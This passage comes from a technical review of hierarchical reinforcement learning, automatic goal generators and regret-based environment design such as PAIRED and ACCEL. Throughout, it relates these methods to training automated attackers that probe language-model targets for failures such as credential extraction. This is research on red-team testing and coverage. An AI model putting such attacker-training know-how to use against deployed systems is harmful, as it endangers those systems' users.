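In each of the four tasks, Explore & Exploit, Switching Ensemble, or both performed about as well as HIRO. Explore & Exploit fell short only in AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble only in AntPush. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps was almost always better than choosing an agent again at every step.

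These methods are simpler than HIRO but keep some of its structure. Both use separate policy networks, and performance dropped when the researchers merged these into one network with several outputs. Explore & Exploit also relies on the researchers' decision to define goals as positions on the floor, which suits navigation. The experiments support exploring in a meaningful space but don't show how to find one. They also don't test transfer to new tasks, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, counts among the field's main benefits.

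### How learned options collapse

HIRO gives its low level a separate reward for reaching each goal. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) instead used the task reward to train everything: the options' policies, their stopping rules and the choice among them. The researcher specifies only the number of options. The update to a stopping rule depends on

A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s),

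where Q(s,o) is the value of continuing with option o and V(s) is the value of making a new choice. When A is negative, the update makes stopping more likely. If the high level always picks the best option, V(s) is the largest of the Q values, so A is never positive. Continuing can't be better than choosing again, because the new choice could be the same option. The update therefore never favours continuing, and options tend to shrink to single steps. Bacon and colleagues noticed this and added 0.01 to A, which lets an option continue if it is nearly the best.

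Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, measured the collapse in Atari games. The average probability of stopping quickly rose to 100%, which means that each option lasted one step. They then charged the agent for switching, which has the effect of adding the cost to A. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the options now lasted for long stretches and ended mostly at intersections. Scores improved as well, up to a point:

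| Switching cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A version that also accounted for future switching penalties gave erratic results. On Asterix, it scored 8,700 with a penalty of 0.025 and 700 with a penalty of 0.01.

An option can also fail in the opposite way, by never stopping and taking over the whole task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains that only the best option in a given state gets updated, so an option that does well early keeps improving while the others don't. In an attacker, this would be mode collapse at the level of strategies. To prevent it, the paper bases stopping on where the options behave differently from one another. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains options to end in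 predictable states. Both methods use these criteria instead of the task reward to decide when an option stops.

Liu and Jing (2026) questioned in *When Do Options Help?* whether option-critic's gains came from options that last more than one step. They returned to its original test, a grid of four rooms, where agents with more options reach the goal faster. In a version that penalizes every step, going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps to the goal from 963 to 117, with a limit of 1,000. When they forced every option to stop after one step, the number still fell from 963 to 122.

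The cause was poor exploration within each option. An option's policy settled on the first action that looked good in a state and then almost never tried another. In one version of the grid, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. Extra options compensated for this because the chance that every option was wrong in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Liu and Jing then improved exploration by making the agent take a random action 10% of the time during training. With this change, a single option needed only 36.5 steps, while eight options needed 85.

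### Where training also benefits

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchy without exploration. Its agents learned simulated robot tasks only from fixed datasets of up to a billion steps. Multi-step returns substantially improved a flat agent on many of the tasks, which fits the shadow-agent result. But on the hardest task, in which a robot arm moves several cubes one after another, methods without a hierarchical policy had success rates at or near zero.

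In the clearest comparison, two agents imitated the same data, one directly and one by first predicting a subgoal. The agent with subgoals did significantly better on some tasks. Park and colleagues think this is because the right joint movement depends on a distant goal in a complicated way, and a subgoal divides the problem into two simpler ones. This training benefit did not appear in the ant experiments, perhaps because their tasks were simpler.

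In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) found another case where flat agents fell behind. They trained agents for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Their hierarchical agent had one option rewarded for points and another for regaining health, and it beat a flat agent that received a weighted sum of the same rewards. A hierarchical agent with only the task reward did no better than the flat ones. In a smaller game, where the agent had to retreat from zombies and heal for dozens of steps without earning points, the flat agents stopped improving after about five kills.

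In their experiments, the benefit of hierarchy depended on the maze. Flat agents solved all the standard point mazes when trained for long enough. In a new G-shaped maze, where the agent starts near the goal but must first move away from it, the hierarchical agent succeeded about 70% of the time and the others never did. But the flat agent with the extra rewards pursued their sum at every step. Henaff and colleagues did not test separate policies that take turns at random, as in Explore & Exploit, so persistent exploration might account for some of the gap.

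A flat policy can also be persistent if it commits to several actions at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) reports that a robot arm trained this way paused less and reached a wider variety of positions early in training.

Much of the recent work on language-model agents uses hierarchy to assign credit to different parts of the output. In *HiPER* (2026), a single model decides whether to switch subgoals, writes the subgoal and picks the action, and each of these three steps has its own learning signal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division in ArCHer, a dialogue method that estimates the value of whole messages but trains the choice of individual tokens. These designs are meant to make training easier, and Nachum and colleagues' result is a reason to check whether they do. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive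 models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) offers some evidence of a training benefit in sequence models. Its baselines started training with high success rates but did not improve on them, which the paper attributes to their lack of proper temporal abstraction.

### A fair control for a two-level attacker

If hierarchy helps mainly through exploration, comparing it with an ordinary flat attacker overstates the value of the hierarchy itself. The right control is a flat attacker that explores just as persistently and sends the target the same number of messages. In a multi-turn attack, this control could pick a strategy at random, keep it for several messages, and then hand over to an attacker trained only on success. It could also switch at random among several flat attackers every few turns. Belaire and colleagues' low-level policy alone was not such a control, because removing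 the guides also removed the variety they brought.

The shadow test would also work for attackers. A tester could train a flat attacker partly on the two-level attacker's conversations. If the flat attacker then did as well, the hierarchy would have been useful for finding attacks but unnecessary for learning them. If it still did worse despite multi-step returns, the result would be closer to the one for Park and colleagues' robot arm, and the hierarchy would be worth keeping. Liu and Jing's result suggests tuning the flat attacker's exploration first, because almost any added structure looks useful when compared with a collapsed baseline.

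The robot experiments measured success at one task at a time, so they don't show that better exploration produces better coverage. An ant needs only one route to its target, and an attacker trained on success can similarly end up using one attack even if it found several while exploring. A test of coverage should count both the distinct failures found during training and those the final attacker can still cause.

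## Goal generators that aim for intermediate difficulty

Explore & Exploit used goals drawn at random and did about as well as HIRO in three of four robot tasks, so a trained goal proposer is only worth training if it beats random goals. Most goal-conditioned methods still use a fixed and often uniform distribution of goals, according to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), even though many of those goals are trivial, unreachable or redundant. As in Tava's attacker training, the learner gains little from a pass/fail reward when every attempt has the same result. If the learner reaches a goal with probability p, two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Several goal proposers therefore look for goals that the learner reaches only some of the time. The evidence for them comes mostly from simulated robots and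 mazes.

### Goal GAN

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to propose positions for a simulated robot to reach. The reward is pass/fail, and R(g) is the robot's probability of reaching goal g in time. A goal has intermediate difficulty if

0.1 ≤ R(g) ≤ 0.9.

The program estimates R(g) from the latest round of training, which includes no more than four attempts at most goals. With four or fewer attempts, any success rate other than 0 or 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The band therefore contains the goals with at least one success and at least one failure, and the exact thresholds hardly matter.

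The generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. It turns random numbers z into a goal G(z), and a second network, the discriminator D, scores goals. Let y be 1 for a goal inside the band and 0 for a goal outside it. The discriminator minimises the average of

y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² + (D(G(z)) + 1)²,

so it learns to give a score of 1 to goals in the band and −1 to all others, including the generator's own. The generator minimises D(G(z))², which pulls its goals towards those in the band. The middle term is new to this method and lets the discriminator learn from rejected goals too.

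In the first experiments, the simulated ant had to reach any point in an open square or a U-shaped maze. Uniform sampling did very poorly in both. The maze takes up at most 36% of the space around it, so most uniformly drawn goals there were impossible. The ant could in principle reach every goal in the open square, but most were probably too hard at first. Goal GAN learned faster than uniform sampling, although only about 20% of the goals it trained on were in the intermediate-difficulty band. It nearly matched a far more resource-intensive method that draws possible goals at random and tests the difficulty of each one.

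In a maze with several routes, the average success rate over all reachable positions rose from 1.4% after one round to 53% after ten and 98% after a hundred. Another test added dimensions to the goal space while keeping the reachable region narrow. With six dimensions, only 0.023% of the space was reachable, so a batch of 300 uniform goals would have about a 7% chance of including a reachable one. Uniform sampling got much worse as dimensions were added, while Goal GAN declined much less. But uniform sampling with a reward for getting closer to the goal solved this task perfectly, because the best route was a straight line. With the same reward, the ant in the earlier tasks learned to stand still. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) also found that random goals covered simple spaces well but were hurt most by adding an irrelevant dimension to the goal space.

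### Setting a goal by reaching it

Asymmetric self-play avoids impossible goals by having one agent, Alice, reach a state before a second agent, Bob, attempts it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced two versions. In one, the program resets the environment and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the other, Bob starts where Alice stopped and must return to Alice's starting state. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are

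R_A = max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −t_B.

If Bob fails, the program sets t_B to the time left in the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and Alice uses 10. Alice earns nothing if Bob also takes 10 steps, 15 if Bob takes 25, and 60 if Bob fails. If Alice uses 30 steps and Bob fails, she earns 20. Alice therefore earns the most by setting the simplest goals that Bob cannot yet reach.

In the repeat version, Bob has the same body and starting state as Alice, so Alice's actions prove that the goal is reachable. The undo version has this guarantee only if the environment is reversible. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, rolling down is far easier than climbing, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version.

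The baseline was an Alice that acted at random. In a corridor of 25 positions, the random Alice gave Bob useful practice at first but later held Bob back, because Bob never encountered a long journey. In a grid world with a key, a door and a light, the random Alice never changed more than one object, while the trained Alice learned to change three.

Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, used the repeat version at OpenAI to train a simulated robot arm to arrange objects on a table. Alice sets up to five goals in an episode, and the rewards no longer depend on time:

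| Alice's goal | Bob's result | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: nothing moved, or an object fell | No attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Valid | Failure | 6 | Up to 1 for each object in place |
| Valid | Success | 1 | The same, plus 5 |
| Valid, but with an object outside the work area | Failure | 3 | Up to 1 for each object in place |
| Valid, but with an object outside the work area | Success | −2 | The same, plus 5 |

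Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without training on those test tasks. An agent trained directly on a fixed mixture of the four tasks learned none of them. With the best hand-designed curricula, it learned at most to push and flip. Plappert and colleagues did not include uniform sampling as a baseline, arguing that random positions on the table would rarely produce interesting goals, such as a block held in the air.

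The comparison does not isolate the effect of Alice's choice of goals, because Bob also learned by imitating Alice's actions after each failure. Without this imitation, Bob failed every test task, so well-chosen goals alone were not enough.

A version for adversarial testing would let Alice cause any failure it could and then reward Bob for causing the same failure from a fresh start. Alice's attack would serve as Bob's demonstration. However, a language model can respond differently to the same message, so Alice's success would show only that the failure was possible, perhaps with very low probability. Researchers have since adapted self-play to language models that set problems for themselves.

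Like other attackers, Alice is pushed to repeat herself. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that an Alice maximising expected reward looks for the single hardest task for Bob, not the whole range of hard tasks. In their swimming task, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that self-play learned faster than uniform sampling in a maze but then got stuck, and the agent was unable to reach the goal from more than 40% of starting positions. This was partly because Alice's policy could represent only one cluster of actions at a time. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices with a penalty for behaving alike.

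### Validity, feasibility and coverage as separate losses

In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) gave the goal proposer, or setter, a separate loss for each property they wanted. The setter receives random numbers z and a desired success rate f, and produces a goal S(z,f) for an agent called the solver. Another network, J, predicts the log-odds that the solver will reach the goal. The three losses are:

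- **Validity:** −log p(S⁻¹(g,f)), averaged over goals g that the solver has reached, whatever goal it was pursuing. This makes the setter more likely to propose goals known to be possible.
- **Feasibility:** (J(g) − log(f/(1 − f)))², averaged over the setter's goals. This matches a goal's predicted difficulty to the requested difficulty.
- **Coverage:** log p(g), averaged over the setter's goals. Minimising it spreads the goals out.

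The validity loss runs the setter backwards to find the random numbers that would produce g, and p is their probability. Coverage here means the spread of goals, not coverage of a target's failures. For a fixed f, the sum of the feasibility and coverage losses is lowest when the setter proposes each goal with probability proportional to exp(−(J(g) − log(f/(1 − f)))²). The GFlowNet attackers use the same principle, with attack success in place of suitable difficulty.

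Racanière and colleagues request values of f drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the setter should produce easy and hard goals as well as intermediate ones. When the goals were positions in an L-shaped room, an untrained setter proposed points outside the room. The validity loss moved the points inside, and they then spread to fill the room.

The ablation, with three runs for each version, gave different results on three tasks:

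| Task | Effect of leaving out losses |
|---|---|
| Find a colour in a 3D room | Several subsets of the losses were enough |
| Combine objects in a grid to match a target object | Validity and coverage were necessary; feasibility made results more consistent |
| Find two given colours side by side in the 3D room | Leaving out any loss made results substantially worse |

The size of the goal space helps explain the difference between the colour tasks. A colour has three coordinates between 0 and 1, and the solver must match it to within a distance of 0.1. A given view therefore satisfies at most about 0.4% of single-colour goals, but only about 0.002% of colour pairs. With the coverage loss alone, the setter spread its goals almost evenly over the colour pairs, and most of those goals were impossible.

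Racanière and colleagues compared the setter with random goals in two environments whose colours changed every episode. Solvers trained by the setter did better than those trained on random goals, and better still when the setter could see the current environment. In the grid, their results were close to those of solvers trained on goals drawn from the true set of possible tasks. But with more objects and colours, even a setter that saw the environment could not reliably produce feasible goals. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) points out a related weakness in Goal GAN, which reuses old goals that may be impossible in a new environment. A tester would have the same problem after updating the target.

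The team also reimplemented Goal GAN. It matched their method when the goals were positions but did worse when they were colours, where it drifted towards goals that were too easy. They suspect that its discriminator used most of its capacity to learn which goals were possible. Goal GAN had mode collapse when they gave it the same generator network as the setter, so they switched to a simpler one.

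Hard goals are not always useful, and Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips. They added a fourth loss that pushes the setter's goals towards a set chosen by the researcher. In the 3D room, the solver learned nothing when trained only on pairs of 12 bright colours, but it learned those pairs much faster from a setter with this loss than from one without it. In the grid, the solver could achieve the chosen goals early on, and training on them directly gave faster progress at first.

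### Giving rare states more weight

Skew-Fit does not measure difficulty. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, wanted a robot to practise reaching every possible state, without knowing in advance which states are possible. The program collects states that the robot has reached and fits a generative model q to them. It then resamples the states with weights

w(s) = q(s)^α, where −1 ≤ α < 0,

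and trains the next model on this sample. Rare states get more weight, so the robot practises reaching them more often.

If q matches the distribution of reached states p exactly, the new distribution is proportional to p(s)^(1+α). Suppose the robot reaches one state nine times as often as another, and from then on reaches its goals in the proportions it receives them. With α = −0.5, the ratio between the two states falls to 3 after one round, about 1.7 after two and 1.3 after three. With α = −1, it falls to 1 after one round.

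In practice q is only an estimate. Pong and colleagues proved that a small enough amount of reweighting still makes the distribution more even, provided that log p(s) and log q(s) are positively correlated. Repeated rounds converge to a uniform distribution if each round increases the entropy until the distribution is uniform, and if small changes in the distribution have small effects on the result. The analysis also assumes unlimited samples, a policy that reaches every valid state with some probability, and reached states at least as varied as the goals. In a finite test, a failure that has never occurred leaves no sample to reweight, however important it is.

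In a grid of four rooms, drawing goals uniformly from past experience kept most of them near the start, while Skew-Fit spread them almost evenly over the rooms. This baseline differs from sampling uniformly over the goal space, which requires knowing which goals are possible. In a labyrinth, only Skew-Fit made significant progress with the simulated ant. Goal GAN was among the methods that failed, mostly by setting goals near the start. In tasks with camera images as goals, earlier methods most often failed because their goal distribution collapsed, for example to images that all showed the door closed. With Skew-Fit, a real robot learned to open a door 95% of the time after about five and a half hours of practice. Without it, the same method had only just begun to open the door after five hours.

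### Noise, clusters and forgotten goals

Rare states are not always worth reaching. A television showing random pictures produces a new image every time, but a robot cannot make a particular picture appear. In *GRIMGEP*, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) found that novelty-based proposers, including Skew-Fit, chose too many of these impossible goals, and that the agents forgot skills they had already learned. An attacker could have the same problem if its target invents a different phone number in every response. Each number looks new, but trying to reproduce one exactly would teach the attacker little.

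The remedy in *GRIMGEP* is to group similar goals and favour groups in which performance is changing. For each group, the program compares average performance in the older and newer halves of its recent history:

learning progress = |older average − newer average|.

If success rises from 0.1 to 0.5, learning progress is 0.4. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.4, learning progress is 0.5, so the agent returns to a skill it is losing. A group of impossible goals scores 0. Within the chosen group, the agent still looks for novel goals. Choosing groups by learning progress improved the novelty-based methods that Kovač and colleagues tested. When Florensa and colleagues used learning progress in place of the difficulty band, the ant learned about equally well, but measuring progress took more attempts.

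Goal GAN and self-play guard against forgetting by reusing earlier goals or opponents. Goal GAN draws one third of its training goals from a store of earlier ones and adds a goal to the store only if it is far enough from those already there. Plappert and colleagues had their self-play agents, Alice and Bob, play against past versions of each other in 20% of games. Goals of the right difficulty can still cluster together, so *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) filters by difficulty and then picks goals that are far apart.

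These methods also depend on a definition of success. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for automatic curricula, lists Goal GAN and setter-solver among the methods that need an expert to specify when a task counts as mastered. It also reports that some methods without expert knowledge were competitive.

### What a difficulty filter hides from a tester

A curriculum needs goals that will improve the learner, so *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) still selects goals of intermediate difficulty. Other environment generators aim for high regret, which is the gap between the learner's score and the best achievable score. A tester, however, wants to find every failure, including those that take no skill to cause and those that almost never happen.

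Suppose a target can fail in ten ways, and an attacker treats each one as a goal and attempts it four times. Goal GAN's filter keeps a goal only if at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

| Kind of failure | Number of kinds | Success chance per attempt | Chance that the filter keeps it |
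|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 0.98 | 8% |
| Middling | 5 | 0.50 | 88% |
| Rare | 3 | 0.02 | 8% |

On average, the filter keeps 4.4 of the five intermediate-difficulty kinds and 0.4 of the other five. Dropping the trivial kinds makes sense for training because the attacker can already cause them, but they may be the most urgent for the developer, since ordinary users could cause them by accident. A log of every success would still contain them, but a list of the generator's current goals probably would not. The attacker may also lose the ability to cause them if it stops training on them.

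A log does not solve the problem of rare failures, because after four failed attempts a goal with a 2% success chance looks the same as an impossible one. The tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching that goal at least once. A curriculum would use those attempts on goals of intermediate difficulty, most of which the tester has already seen succeed. Rare failures still matter, since one with a 2% chance per attempt would occur about 20,000 times in a million attempts.

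In a maze, dropping hard goals is usually temporary. Florensa and colleagues assume that learning to reach one position helps the robot reach nearby ones, so goals that are too hard now will reach intermediate difficulty later. But learning to cause one kind of failure may not help an attacker cause another. For example, practice at extracting credentials may do nothing to make an unauthorised payment more likely. And if a failure is rare because of randomness in the target, a more skilled attacker may not cause it any more often.

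Setter-solver's range of difficulties suits a tester better than a fixed band because it still requests some very easy and very hard goals. But if its goals match the requested difficulties exactly, only 2% of them will have a success chance below 0.02, and some of those may be impossible. A tester could use any of these proposers to train the attacker, then choose the test goals separately and attempt every kind of failure on the list repeatedly. Florensa and colleagues evaluated their robots similarly, using a uniform grid of positions in the maze instead of the generator's goals.

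## Environment generators rewarded for regret: PAIRED and its successors

A goal proposer that uses only one learner's results cannot distinguish an impossible goal from one that is too hard for now, because the learner fails at both. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which uses a second agent to separate the two cases. PAIRED generates whole environments instead of goals, which brings it close to adversarial testing. The generator corresponds to the attacker, each environment to a test case, and the agent in training to the target.

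### Paying for the gap between two agents

The developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A level is one complete choice of these settings. In the maze experiments, the generator placed the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid, one per step. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempted each level several times. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train, and the antagonist shows what is achievable.

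The generator's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, or how far it falls short of the best achievable score:

regret ≈ antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score.

The generator and the antagonist learn to widen this gap, and the protagonist learns to close it. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0. Using average scores for both agents to keep the arithmetic simple, three levels might give these results:

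| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Reward for a pure adversary | Reward for PAIRED's generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Winding maze | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pure adversary receives the negative of the protagonist's score, so it does best by walling in the goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing. PAIRED's generator receives no reward for that level because the antagonist fails too. Dennis and colleagues saw the difference in a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could push. Once they stopped limiting the adversary's strength, a pure adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

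A reward for speed also steers the generator towards easier levels. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken)/(step limit). With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist earns 0.91 if it needs 25 steps and 0.64 if it needs 100. If the protagonist fails both levels, the shorter one has the higher regret. The generator therefore earns the most from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, much like Alice in asymmetric self-play. It has to build harder levels as the protagonist improves.

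### The minimax-regret guarantee

A minimax-regret policy keeps its largest regret on any level as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has such a policy if training has reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three learners can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and if the generator and antagonist also cannot gain by changing together. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy in such a game minimises the worst possible loss.

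Two examples from their appendix show what minimax regret avoids. In both, a score of 75 or more is a success. In the first, policy A scores 75 on all five levels, while five other policies each score 0 on one level and 100 on the rest. Those five each average 80, so training on random levels favours one of them over A, although each fails a level. Minimax regret selects A because its regret is never more than 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

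In the second example, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximizing the worst score favors the policy that always fails, because 0 is better than −1. Minimax regret favors the policy that succeeds, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the other. More generally, if some policy succeeds on every solvable level and the gap between success and failure is large enough, every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on every solvable level. A target trained to that point would have no avoidable failures left on levels the generator can build.

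The guarantee is much weaker if the antagonist and generator do not coordinate. In that case, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level at equilibrium, since it could always copy the antagonist, but this guarantees little if the antagonist performs poorly. The proof also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

In the first experiments, the PAIRED protagonist solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a hard maze in 18%. An agent trained against a pure adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and one trained on random levels solved neither. But Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the random generator in that comparison could place only 25 blocks. When they gave both generators 50 blocks, the agent trained on random levels did better than PAIRED's.

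### Selecting from random levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, improved training without learning to generate anything. Before each episode, their program either draws a new random level or replays an old one. It scores a level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value predictions during its latest attempt, on the theory that large errors mean the agent still has something to learn there. The program then ranks the levels by score and replays each with a probability proportional to

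(1/rank)^(1/β).

With β = 0.5 and three levels, the probabilities are about 73%, 18% and 8%. Because scores go out of date as the agent changes, the program also gives some probability to levels it has not replayed for a long time. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, this method performed significantly better than uniform sampling on unseen levels in ten games.

The 2021 paper introduced a robust version that changed the score to an estimate of regret and trained the agent only on replayed levels. It used new random levels only for scoring. Excluding them from training discards data, but this follows from the theory. Suppose a share p of the training levels has been selected for high regret and the rest are random. At equilibrium, the agent's worst regret can exceed the best possible value by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of scores. If scores run from 0 to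 1, the excess can reach 0.2 when p = 0.9 and 1 when p = 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing in the second case. Training only on selected levels, so that p = 1, removes the excess.

Jiang and colleagues compared these methods on eight test mazes, after training with 25 blocks:

| Source of training levels | Mean test score |
|---|---|
| Pure adversary | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| PAIRED's generator with replay | 0.4 |
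| Random | 0.4 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 0.5 |
| Robust version | 0.6 |
| Robust version, twice as many steps | 0.7 |

In the last row, the robust version had as many learning updates as the original. After 3 billion training steps, PAIRED still performed worse than both replay methods did after fewer than 250 million. With 50 blocks, random mazes were complex enough that agents trained on them, with or without replay, solved most of the test mazes almost every time, which left little room for selecting mazes to improve the results.

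The ranking was similar in a car-racing game, where a level is a track drawn through up to 12 points and the test tracks copy 20 Formula One circuits. Robust replay did best and random tracks gave moderate results. PAIRED's generator did worse than random tracks, even with replay.

Replay can only select from what the random generator produces, and Jiang and colleagues warn that random search may fail in larger spaces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which reduces this dependence. After replaying a level, ACCEL makes a few small random edits to saved levels, estimates the regret of each edited level, and saves those that score high enough. Later edits build on these saved levels, so many small steps can produce a complex maze even if a random draw almost never would. Rainbow Teaming similarly searches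 for attacks by rewriting those already in its grid. ACCEL trains one agent and no generator, and runs on a single desktop graphics card.

### Why PAIRED's generator fell behind

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, traced PAIRED's poor results partly to a form of mode collapse, in which the generator settled on a narrow set of designs and its mazes grew sparser during training. The generator's learning problem is hard because it receives only one reward, after placing all the blocks, and the two agents that determine that reward keep changing.

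The other problem was that the protagonist could fall behind and never recover. In the racing game, the first tracks exploited its weaknesses so heavily that it stopped improving. The antagonist kept doing well on simple tracks, so the generator could maintain the gap without building anything else. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive tracks that were easy for the antagonist, even though both used the same learning algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

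Mediratta and colleagues gave all three learners an entropy bonus to keep their behaviour varied. They also added a penalty that pulls the protagonist's policy towards the antagonist's, and in a two-way version the antagonist's towards the protagonist's. Plappert and colleagues' self-play robots, in which Bob imitated Alice after failing, suggested this imitation term. The table shows average test results for each version and for the selection method that Mediratta and colleagues compared it with:

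| Version | Racing score | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, up to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| With bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Robust replay | 531 | 0.64 | not listed |
| ACCEL | not listed | not listed | 0.61 |

The repairs made a large difference, but a different version was best in each column. Mediratta and colleagues also chose the settings using some of the same tracks and mazes that appear in the final test. A repaired version clearly beat selection only in racing, and it needed imitation to do so. With only the entropy bonus, which addresses the generator's collapse, PAIRED was slightly behind robust replay. The winning margin may therefore come more from an easier learning problem for the protagonist than from better tracks, since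 robust replay has no second agent to imitate.

Another experiment replaced the trained generator with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gap between two agents as the score. On the mazes with up to 60 blocks, this version scored 0.50, about the same as the trained generator with an entropy bonus.

### Regret that no training can remove

Even with better optimisation, a generator that maximises regret can stop the agent from learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. They give the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm, where the agent cannot see which arm it is. The reward is 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0, while a policy suited to that particular maze would get 1. Its regret therefore stays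 at 1 however long it trains. If the reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, regret there never exceeds 0.9. The generator then builds only T-mazes, and the agent stops learning even though it could still improve on the ordinary ones.

They demonstrated this in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling a wrong one earns −1. When the agent cannot see which lever is correct, these rewards are multiplied by ten, so guessing averages about −9.7, a regret of about 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, regret cannot exceed 2. Robust replay with exact regret as its score trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden version, and the agent then did badly even when it could see the correct lever.

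Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the levels with the highest regret. It then sets aside every level that the agent cannot distinguish from those, holds the agent's behaviour on them roughly fixed, and looks for the highest regret among the rest. In the lever game, the agent learned to pull the visible lever every time. Using ReMiDi requires knowing which observations can occur in which levels, which is hard to work out outside small simulations. Beukman and colleagues designed their tasks to have unavoidable regret, and they say it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing estimates of regret are imprecise.

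PAIRED's own regret estimate can create a similar problem by chance, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Suppose both agents have a 50% chance of success on a level and each makes four attempts. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so its best score averages 0.94, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The generator earns 0.44 on average for a level on which neither agent is better. A generator would have many such opportunities with a language model that samples its responses at random.

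### Estimates that follow the success rate

Replay methods normally train one agent, so they estimate regret from that agent's attempts and its value predictions. Positive value loss averages how much better than predicted an attempt goes at each moment, counting moments that go worse as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted value from the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. Both estimates are low for levels the agent has never solved, which keeps out impossible levels but also penalises the hardest solvable ones.

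Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that in practice these estimates track the agent's success rate more than its regret, so they favour levels that the agent already solves often. If an agent solves a solvable pass/fail level with probability p, its true regret is 1 − p. Rutherford and colleagues tested an idealised method that scored levels by 1 − p and drew only solvable ones. In a simulated navigation task, it was the only baseline that matched their own method. All the methods had similar average success over the full range of levels, but they differed on the levels where each agent did worst. The same score worked badly for choosing among all random levels, because impossible levels have p = 0 and therefore the highest score.

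Their own method scores a level by

p(1 − p),

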